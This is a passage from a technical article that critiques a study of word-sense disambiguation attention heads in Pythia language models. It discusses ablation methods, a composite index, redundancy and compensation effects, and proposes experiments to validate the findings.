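| "Soon the glass broke" and "The glass soon broke" | the distance, for a verb target |
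| "She liked marinated Scottish lamb" and "She often marinated Scottish lamb" | the cue's category and relation |
| "Each spring the pond drains" and "They cleaned the pond drains" | the target's category and relation |
| "He swung the bat" and "He described the bat" | whether the cue settles the sense |

The comparison in the top row needs no new sentences, because RAW-C already contains both kinds of modifier. A researcher would only have to label each cue as an adjective or a noun and average the attention scores separately. The cues themselves differ, so the comparison has to cover many words, but it would show whether a head like (3,1) attends more to adjectives or equally to both kinds of modifier.

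A cue's part of speech can't be completely separated from its relation to the noun. English nouns and adjectives can both modify a noun, so "wooden" and "baseball" make a clean comparison, but a verb that comes before a noun usually takes that noun as its object. Changing "marinated" into a verb therefore also changes its relation to "lamb".

For verb targets, a researcher could borrow the structure of Timkey and Linzen's sentences. "The glass near the fence broke" and "The fence near the glass broke" contain the same words. A head that links verbs to their subjects should attend to "glass" in the first and "fence" in the second, while a head that attends to the nearest noun should do the reverse.

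### Heads that attend to any uncommon word

The comparison between "swung" and "described" matters most for the heads in 410M that passed the part-of-speech test. Besides the cue, the only words before the target are "He" and "the" in "He swung the bat", and "The" and "was" in "The pond was drained". The cue is therefore the only content word that the target can attend to, apart from itself, so a head that skips common function words would pass whether the cue is a verb or a noun.

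*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) sorts heads in translation models into those that attend to a neighbouring token, those that follow a grammatical relation and those that attend to the rarest tokens in the sentence. A rare-word head could attend to "marinated", "swung" and "pond" without responding to their grammar or to whether they settle a sense. It could also attend to "friendly" even with "sort of" in between. It might pass the subtraction test too, because the average attention to previous tokens includes attention to common words like "the". "Described" should be about as common as "swung" in the training data, so the comparison would show whether a head responds to the sense or just to a less common word.

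This explanation is particularly plausible for Heads (1,7) and (1,14), because they are in the first layer. No token has received information from any other token at that point. For a first-layer head, the match between the target $w_t$ and an earlier word $w_s$ therefore has the form

$$\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}} = f(w_t,\, w_s,\, t - s)$$

so it depends only on which two words they are and how far apart they stand. Head (1,14) can't tell whether "marinated" is a verb or a modifier in a particular sentence. Its attention score may change a little between "She liked marinated Scottish lamb" and "She often marinated Scottish lamb", but only because "liked" and "often" compete differently for attention. If the score stays the same, we shouldn't take this as evidence that the head has learned to ignore grammar.

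A first-layer head can still be useful by moving information about "swung" to "bat", which later components can use to interpret the two words together. The head could also have learned to associate "bat" with "swung", but a general tendency to attend to content words over function words is a simpler explanation, and the test doesn't rule it out. Heads (4,7) and (6,10) can use information from earlier layers, so they are more likely to respond to the sentence as a whole.

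### The disambiguation index

410M has 384 heads, too many to discuss one by one, so Rivière and Trott combined their results into a single score for each head, the disambiguation index. It is the average of five z-scores:

$$I_h = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{x_{h,k} - \bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $x_{h,k}$ is the result of head $h$ on measure $k$, and $\bar{x}_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that measure over all the heads. A z-score of 2 means that a head is two standard deviations above the average head. The five measures are:

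1. the regression coefficient that relates the head's attention to R² over training
2. its average attention to noun cues at the end of training
3. its average attention to verb cues at the end of training
4. the t-statistic from the test that subtracts attention to previous tokens in general
5. its average attention to the cue across "sort of" at the end of training

Most heads had low scores, and Rivière and Trott suggest that a score above about 2 counts as high. They later disabled the six highest-scoring heads, (1,14), (4,7), (1,3), (2,3), (6,10) and (1,13), to see whether the model needs them.

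An average can hide large differences between the five measures. Here are the z-scores of two invented heads:

| Measure | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Attention to noun cues | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Attention to verb cues | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Subtraction test | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Attention across "sort of" | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| **Average (the index)** | **2.1** | **2.1** |
| **Minimum** | **1.9** | **−0.2** |

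Both heads have an index of 2.1, but only Head A scores well on every measure. Head B is close to average on everything except the regression coefficient. A rule based on each head's lowest score would keep Head A and drop Head B.

A z-score of 9.5 is extreme but possible in a group of this size, where the maximum is about 19.5. The regression coefficient is the measure most likely to produce such a high z-score, since it can be huge for a head whose attention barely rises during training. Three of the top six heads are in layer 1, where Rivière and Trott generally found the largest coefficients. The layer alone doesn't show whether large coefficients put these heads in the top six, but the five separate z-scores would.

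The index also penalises a head very little for failing on one part of speech. Suppose the average head gives verb cues 0.08 of its attention, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A head that gives them none gets a z-score of −0.8, which lowers its index by only 0.16. A head that gives them 0.60 gets a z-score of 5.2, which raises its index by 1.04. A head can therefore give verb cues no attention and still get a high index by attending strongly to cues of other parts of speech.

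Something like this may have happened with the real heads. The table shows which heads Rivière and Trott name as passing each test. They give examples and may not list every head that passed, so a blank doesn't mean that a head failed.

| Head | Subtraction test | Across "sort of" | Noun and verb cues | Top six on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,14) | named | named | named | yes |
| (1,7) | | named | named | no |
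| (4,7) | | | named | yes |
| (6,10) | | | named | yes |
| (1,3), (2,3), (1,13) | | | | yes |

Head (1,14) is the only head named for all three tests. Head (1,7) attended to the cue across "sort of" and with both parts of speech, but three heads that aren't named for any test have a higher index than (1,7).

With a minimum rule, a single noisy measurement can eliminate a good head, and the score for noun cues could easily be noisy because it rests on only a few dozen ambiguous verbs. It would also make sense to leave the regression coefficient out of the minimum, because a head that already attended to the cue before R² began to rise could have a low coefficient and still be important in the finished model. The simplest solution is to publish all five values and use the minimum of the attention scores to check the average.

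### More abstract heads, or more heads to choose from

Rivière and Trott tentatively explain why 410M has robust heads and 14M doesn't. The larger model has more parameters, which may give it more opportunity for what they call functional abstraction. On this reading, heads in 14M perform low-level operations that happen to help with disambiguation, such as attending to the previous token, while some heads in 410M do something closer to disambiguation itself.

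But 410M also has 16 times as many heads, and in a larger group we would expect to find more heads that pass any given set of tests. The four heads named for attending to both nouns and verbs make up about 1% of the 384. If heads in 14M had the same chance of passing, independently of each other, the probability that none of its 24 would pass is

$$\left(1 - \frac{4}{384}\right)^{24} \approx 0.78$$

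So even if robust heads were equally common in both models, we would find none in 14M more than three quarters of the time. This probability is lower if more than four heads in 410M are robust, but finding no robust head in one small model is still weak evidence that size makes heads more abstract.

Trott's results for previous-token attention don't resolve this. He found that the highest score of any head is greater in larger Pythia models, but a model with more heads could have a higher maximum even if its typical head were no more specialised.

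Testing the nine other training runs of 14M would make the comparison fairer and take little compute. Rivière and Trott tested only the main release with the "sort of" and part-of-speech sentences, but all ten runs together contain 240 heads. If robust heads were as common in 14M as in 410M, the chance of finding none among 240 would be about 8%, again assuming that the heads are independent. Finding none would therefore favour the abstraction reading, while finding two or three would suggest that 410M mainly has more heads to choose from.

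The comparison should use the same attention threshold in both models, not the index, which measures each head relative to the others in its own model. The comparison should also include neutral cues such as "described". Without them, a larger model could seem to have more abstract heads when it only has more heads that skip function words.

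## Testing whether the heads matter by intervening on them

Head (1,14) in Pythia-410M attends to the cue even when "sort of" comes between the cue and the ambiguous word, and it does so for both noun and verb cues. That doesn't show that the model uses this head to distinguish lamb the meat from lamb the animal. The head may copy something from "marinated" that is irrelevant to the sense, such as the fact that it modifies a noun. Or it may copy the information that disambiguates "lamb" while several other heads copy the same information. Researchers test the head's role by disabling it and measuring how well the model still distinguishes the two senses.

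### How Rivière and Trott disabled heads

Rivière and Trott overwrote a head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. In the zero version, they filled both matrices with zeros. In the step-1 version, they reset both matrices to their values after the first training step, when the model had learned almost nothing. They then recalculated R² on the original RAW-C noun sentences and compared it with the intact model's R² at the same checkpoint.

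Overwriting any head might do some damage, so they also overwrote control heads. In the 14M model, the target heads were (3,1) and (3,2), overwritten separately and together, and the controls were (3,3) and (3,4). In the 410M model, the targets were the six heads with the highest disambiguation index. Each was paired with a lower-index control head from the same layer, because damage in layer 1 can spread through more of the model than damage in layer 6.

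### What a head does after zeroing

Setting the query and key matrices to zero doesn't remove the head. Its effect on attention depends on whether the model has biases, which are learned vectors that it adds after multiplying by a matrix:

$$q_t = x_t W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_s = x_s W_K + b_K$$

Here $x_t$ is the head's input vector at position $t$. If the head has no biases and its query and key matrices are zero, every query and key is zero. All the dot products are then equal, so "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" gives each of the five words an attention score of 0.20.

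With biases, every token has the same query, $b_Q$, and the same key, $b_K$, whatever the word. Rotary position encoding still rotates them according to position, so their dot product depends only on how far apart the tokens are.

Pythia almost certainly has these biases. It uses the GPT-NeoX architecture, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a setting for that architecture, on by default, that adds biases to the query, key, value and output calculations. The setting is also on in the configuration file of a model derived from Pythia-14M on Hugging Face. Rivière and Trott mention zeroing the matrices but not the biases.

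If they left the biases in place, a previous-token head could still work, partly or fully. According to the same file, the model rotates a quarter of each 14M head's 32 coordinates. These form four pairs, which turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token under the standard formula. One fast pair is enough to favour the previous token, as in the invented head that gave it 83% of its attention. A head that got this preference entirely from its biases would behave exactly as before, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that the head doesn't matter.

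This matters most for Head (3,2), which seems to attend largely by position. A researcher can check whether the ablation worked by printing the attention scores afterward. If "lamb" still attends to "marinated" with a score of 0.7, zeroing the matrices hasn't disabled the head's attention to the cue.

A head with uniform attention still writes to the residual stream. The invented disambiguating head introduced at the start gave the cue 0.73 of its attention, adding 1.46 to the food coordinate for "marinated" and −1.46 for "friendly". When uniform attention reduces the cue's share to 0.20, the head adds 0.40 and −0.40. The cosine distance between the two vectors for "lamb" falls from 0.38 to about 0.035, but the head still pushes them in opposite directions.

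R² may barely change when a head's attention is made uniform. Suppose that the head is the only source of the separation and that every target is the fifth word. If uniform attention shrinks the head's contribution by the same factor in every sentence, the distances shrink by roughly that factor too, and R² stays about the same. So the ablation tests whether the model needs the head's focused attention, and it can underestimate how much the model needs the head.

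A cleaner intervention would replace the head's output at "lamb" with its average over that word's four sentences. The head would then add the same vector for both senses, so any difference it had made between them would disappear. This is a form of mean ablation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes mean ablation as less likely than zeroing a head's output to produce activations that never occur in normal use.

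### What 14M lost

All the figures in this table are differences between target and control heads:

| Model and layer | Measure | Zero version | Step-1 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M, layer 3 | R² lost | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 14M, layer 3 | share of intact R² retained | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| 410M, average over layers | R² lost | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 410M, average over layers | share of intact R² retained | −0.007 | −0.004 |
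| 410M, layer 24 | R² lost | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |

For 14M, these are substantial losses. The intact model's final R² is 0.15, so a loss of 0.03 is a fifth of it. The figures come from regressions over all the checkpoints, and the effect grew later in training, so the finished model may have lost more. The share of R² retained is less reliable early in training, when R² is close to zero, because a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 would count as losing half.

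The step-1 version may do more damage because the early weights make attention vary between sentences in ways unrelated to word sense, which adds noise to the distances. But intervening on the control heads may also have done less damage in that version, which would increase the difference between target and control heads even if intervening on the target heads did no extra damage.

The controls are the weakest part of the 14M experiment. Layer 3 has only four heads, so (3,3) and (3,4) were the only possible controls from that layer. If importance had nothing to do with attention to the cue, the two targets would still have a 1 in 6 chance of being the most important pair. The very small p-values in the regressions don't change this, because they come from many checkpoints of the same four heads. Repeating the ablation in the nine other training runs would provide much better evidence.

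Comparison with the control heads also can't show that the damage is specific to disambiguation. Rivière and Trott chose these heads because their attention to the cue didn't rise with R², and they may contribute little to any task. It would help to measure how well the ablated model predicts ordinary text, and to check whether it still assigns a higher probability to "wooden beam" than to "beam wooden".

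Of the two target heads, ablating (3,1) did more harm early in training and ablating (3,2) did more harm later. Rivière and Trott tentatively call this shift "passing the baton". Ablating both heads reduced performance more consistently throughout training. In "friendly sort of lamb", head (3,2) attended mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb". The finished 14M model therefore seems to rely, at least for the original sentences, on a head that finds the cue largely by its position.

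### Why 410M lost so little

Rivière and Trott estimate that the loss in the 14M model is about 30 times the loss in the 410M model. Several differences between the experiments exaggerate this contrast but don't account for all of it.

One is the choice of checkpoints. From step 1 onwards, 410M has 19, of which 10 come before step 1000, when there was little disambiguation to damage. Nearly all of 14M's 154 checkpoints come later. The losses in 410M were also greatest in the first 12 of its 24 layers. If all the loss came from those layers and from step 1000 onwards, the average loss there would be roughly

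$$0.001 \times \frac{24}{12} \times \frac{19}{9} \approx 0.004$$

That is still less than 1% of the model's final R² of 0.524.

410M also has 16 times as many heads as the smaller model, so a single head is a much smaller part of it. Rivière and Trott describe the 410M results as the effect of ablating individual heads.

Rivière and Trott also chose the heads differently in the two models. In 14M, they targeted heads that attended strongly to the cue in the original sentences, while in 410M they targeted heads that did well on an index that rewards robustness to altered sentences. They acknowledge that the most robust heads need not be the ones most involved in the original sentences. An ordinary previous-token head could account for most of the disambiguation in those sentences. We can't tell whether 410M depends on its heads less than 14M does until someone ablates the 410M heads that attend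 most to the cue in "marinated lamb".

### Several heads doing the same job

Rivière and Trott favor redundancy as the explanation, meaning that different heads have overlapping functions. They cite Michel, Levy and Neubig's *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). According to Kadem and Zheng, that study removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance. The heads with the highest average attention weights weren't always the most important.

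These results make redundancy plausible in 410M, but being able to remove most heads individually without much effect doesn't show that they are redundant, since some may do nothing useful for the task. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads have the same function, removing either one has a small effect and removing both has a large one.

Suppose an intact model has an R² of 0.52. Removing either Head A or Head B lowers it to 0.51, but removing both lowers it to 0.35. The separate drops add up to 0.02, while the joint drop is 0.17, so each head must have been compensating for the other's removal. If the joint drop were also 0.02, there would be no sign of overlap between these two heads.

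### Later layers making up for the loss

Ablating one layer can also change what later layers do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the most likely next token. In one example, attention layer 20 raised that token's score much more when they ablated attention layer 18 than when they left it intact.

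McGrath and colleagues distinguish a layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the token's score, from its total effect, which is how much the score falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. If a layer adds 2.0 but the score falls by only 0.7 without it, the later layers have made up the other 1.3. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation might also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

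Late feed-forward layers often lowered the likely token's score, and many lowered it less when an attention layer had contributed less. This produced some of the compensation without any other component taking over the attention layer's role.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of opposition without any ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and it reversed more when the previous layer had added more. If one layer adds 1.0 to the food coordinate and the next removes 0.3 in response, ablating the first lowers the coordinate by only 0.7, even though no other head has replaced its contribution.

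It isn't clear whether this happens in Pythia, which they didn't test. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. In the open model OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, after about 0.5 trillion tokens. Pythia's training ended after about 0.3 trillion tokens, which may have been too few for the pattern to appear, though the models differ in other ways too.

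Compensation can explain why the effect in 410M disappears by the last layer. The targeted heads are in layers 1 to 6, and the best R² comes from layer 24, so at least 18 layers could compensate. Compensation doesn't easily explain why the effect is already so small in the first 12 layers, unless it happens almost immediately.

For 14M, Rivière and Trott measured in layer 3 itself how much removing a layer-3 head mattered, and compensation there is practically impossible. According to the configuration file, the attention heads and the feed-forward network in each layer receive the same input, rather than running one after the other as in the standard design. Nothing else in layer 3 can therefore compensate for the missing head. The effect was weaker after layer 3, as we would expect if later layers compensated for some of it. So part of the contrast between 14M and 410M comes from where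 in each model they measured the effect.

### Looking at what a head writes

A head might also attend to the cue without contributing anything that separates the senses, and its attention score can't show this. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, introduced LOCOS, a method that measures what a head writes as well as where it attends. They designed it to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer requires understanding a passage instead of copying the words that match the question.

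For each head and each token $s$ in the text, LOCOS computes how much the head's output from that token raises the score of the correct answer:

$$\phi_{t \to s} = \bigl(\alpha_{t \to s}\, v_s W_O\bigr) \cdot u_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $u_{\text{answer}}$ is the direction that the model's final matrix associates with the answer token. In Gema and colleagues' illustration, the answer is "Yuki" and the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention score of 0.30 but adds nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its $\phi$ is about 0. Head B has a $\phi$ of 1.3, but ranking the heads by attention would put it below Head A because it gives "Eiffel Tower" a score of only 0.08.

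Each head's score is the sum of $\phi$ over the relevant passage minus the contribution from the rest of the text, adjusted for length. The ablation replaces the query of each top-scoring head with an average query, so the head still writes to the residual stream.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after ablating 50 heads. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

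| How the researchers chose the heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Earlier method, based on attention to copied tokens | 0.292 |
| Same comparison as LOCOS, using attention scores alone | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402. About half of the improvement over the earlier method came from comparing the passage with the rest of the text, and the other half from including what the head writes. In the other models, LOCOS clearly beat the attention-only version in two and roughly matched it in two. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better when 20 or 50 heads were ablated. Attention alone is therefore a reasonable first guide to which heads matter, but it is less reliable than LOCOS.

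The experiment also shows why researchers should ablate groups of heads. Ablating the top five LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L only to 0.321. Ablating all 50 left simple arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts near their normal levels, so the heads were not simply important for every task. Rivière and Trott's experiments did not include a similar check on other tasks.

Gema and colleagues considered the objection that their test is circular, since removing heads that raise an answer's score will make the answer less likely. As a control, they ablated the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which did little damage. They argue that these heads raise the answer's score from elsewhere in the text. But a head also gets a negative score if it lowers the answer's score from the relevant passage, and removing such a head wouldn't hurt, so the control answers the objection only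 in part. The original ablation provides better evidence, because it also reduced accuracy on two long-text benchmarks that they hadn't used to choose the heads, from 0.55 to 0.08 on one and from 0.62 to 0.20 on the other.

LOCOS needs some changes before it can be used on the "lamb" example. It measures only what a head adds directly to the final prediction, and Gema and colleagues say that assuming this direct effect is more accurate for heads near the output. The target heads in the 410M model are in layers 1 to 6, so later layers may transform their contribution many times. There is also no single correct answer token after "She liked the marinated lamb".

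A researcher could instead use the direction $d$ that separates the two senses at a chosen layer, which is the average vector for "lamb" in a separate set of meat sentences minus the average in animal sentences. The head's contribution from the cue along this direction is $(\alpha\, v_{\text{cue}} W_O) \cdot d$. A disambiguating head should give a higher value for "marinated" than for "friendly". If the two values are the same, the head does not separate the senses along $d$, however strongly it attends to the cues.

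### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations for 410M's small loss make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the head writes from the cue | Loss when ablating several similar heads | Later components after the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Differs between the senses | Much more than the separate losses added together | Need not change |
| Later compensation | Differs between the senses | Large if the group includes the compensating heads | Some contribute more, or oppose less |
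| No contribution | Doesn't differ between the senses | No more than for random heads | Little relevant change |

For the group ablation, a researcher could rank 410M's heads by their attention to the cue in the original sentences, then ablate the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They would need to compare each group with many random groups that have the same number of heads from each layer, which is possible because each layer in 410M has 16 heads. If ablating the top 16 heads impairs disambiguation little more than ablating 16 random ones, redundancy among the strongly attending heads is an unlikely explanation.

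The most direct test changes only what the head takes from the cue. Run both lamb sentences and record the head's value vectors for "marinated" and "friendly". Then, in the first sentence, replace the head's output at "lamb" with

$$\tilde{o}_{\text{lamb}} = o_{\text{lamb}} + \alpha \left(v_{\text{friendly}} - v_{\text{marinated}}\right) W_O$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention score from "lamb" to "marinated". The attention scores and the contributions from all other tokens stay as they were. The patches by Scott and colleagues copied the whole vector for the target, which includes everything the model has computed there, so they couldn't isolate one head's contribution.

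If this patch moves "lamb" towards the animal sense, the head carries information about the sense from the cue. The researcher should measure the movement just after the head's layer and again at layer 24. If the movement is large at first and then disappears, later layers have either corrected it or replaced it with information from another route. Patching one head at a time can miss redundancy at the final layer, so the experiment should also patch groups of heads.

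To test whether later components compensate for a head's removal, the researcher can ablate the head while holding the outputs of all later heads and feed-forward networks at their values in the intact model. If the loss at layer 24 is greater than when those outputs can change, the later components were compensating for part of the ablation's effect.

### Causal effects on altered sentences

The largest gap in Rivière and Trott's evidence is that they measured the effects of ablation only on the original RAW-C sentences, for which they had human ratings. We know that some heads in 410M *attend* to the cue in the altered sentences, but we don't know whether they help the model disambiguate any of those sentences.

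As a first test that needs no new ratings, a researcher can measure how much further apart different-sense pairs are than same-sense pairs in the "sort of" sentences, then see how much ablating a head shrinks this gap. In 14M, if head (3,2) finds the cue by position, ablating it should shrink the gap more in the original sentences than in those with "sort of". Ablating head (3,1) should shrink it more when "sort of" separates the cue from the target. Preferably, (3,1) would be tested at a checkpoint where it still contributes to the original sentences.

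If ablating Head (3,2) does just as much damage when "sort of" comes between "friendly" and the ambiguous word, the head is probably getting information about "friendly" from "of". The same comparison for verb cues would show whether Heads (4,7) and (6,10) help the model interpret "bat" after "swung", or only attend to the verb.

The validation steps, from sentence design to intervention, are:

| Validation step | Claim it supports | Failure it detects |
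|---|---|---|
| Compare different-sense with same-sense pairs | The model separates the senses at this layer | Any change of context moves the vector just as far |
| Measure attention from target to cue | The head takes information directly from the cue's position | The head hardly attends to the cue |
| Repeat the search in other training runs | Similar heads develop from different starting weights | The head is a fluke of one run |
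| Move the cue and add neutral modifiers | The head's attention follows the cue | The head attends to the previous token or to any modifier |
| Change the cue's part of speech at a fixed distance | The head's attention isn't limited to one kind of cue | The head follows one grammatical relation |
| Use a single-sense target such as "pork" | The head responds to ambiguity in particular | The head combines modifiers with nouns in general |
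| Measure what the head writes from the cue | The head's output differs between the senses | The head attends without contributing |
| Print the attention scores after an ablation | The ablation removed the focus on the cue | Biases preserve the head's attention pattern |
| Ablate the head and several controls, and test other abilities | Disambiguation depends on this head in particular | The ablation damages the model in general |
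| Ablate groups of heads | Disambiguation depends on the group | Redundant heads hide each other's effects |
| Hold later components fixed during an ablation | The head contributes even if the final loss is small | Later layers compensate |
| Repeat the ablation on altered sentences | The head's causal role extends to other positions and parts of speech | The head's attention is robust but its effect isn't |
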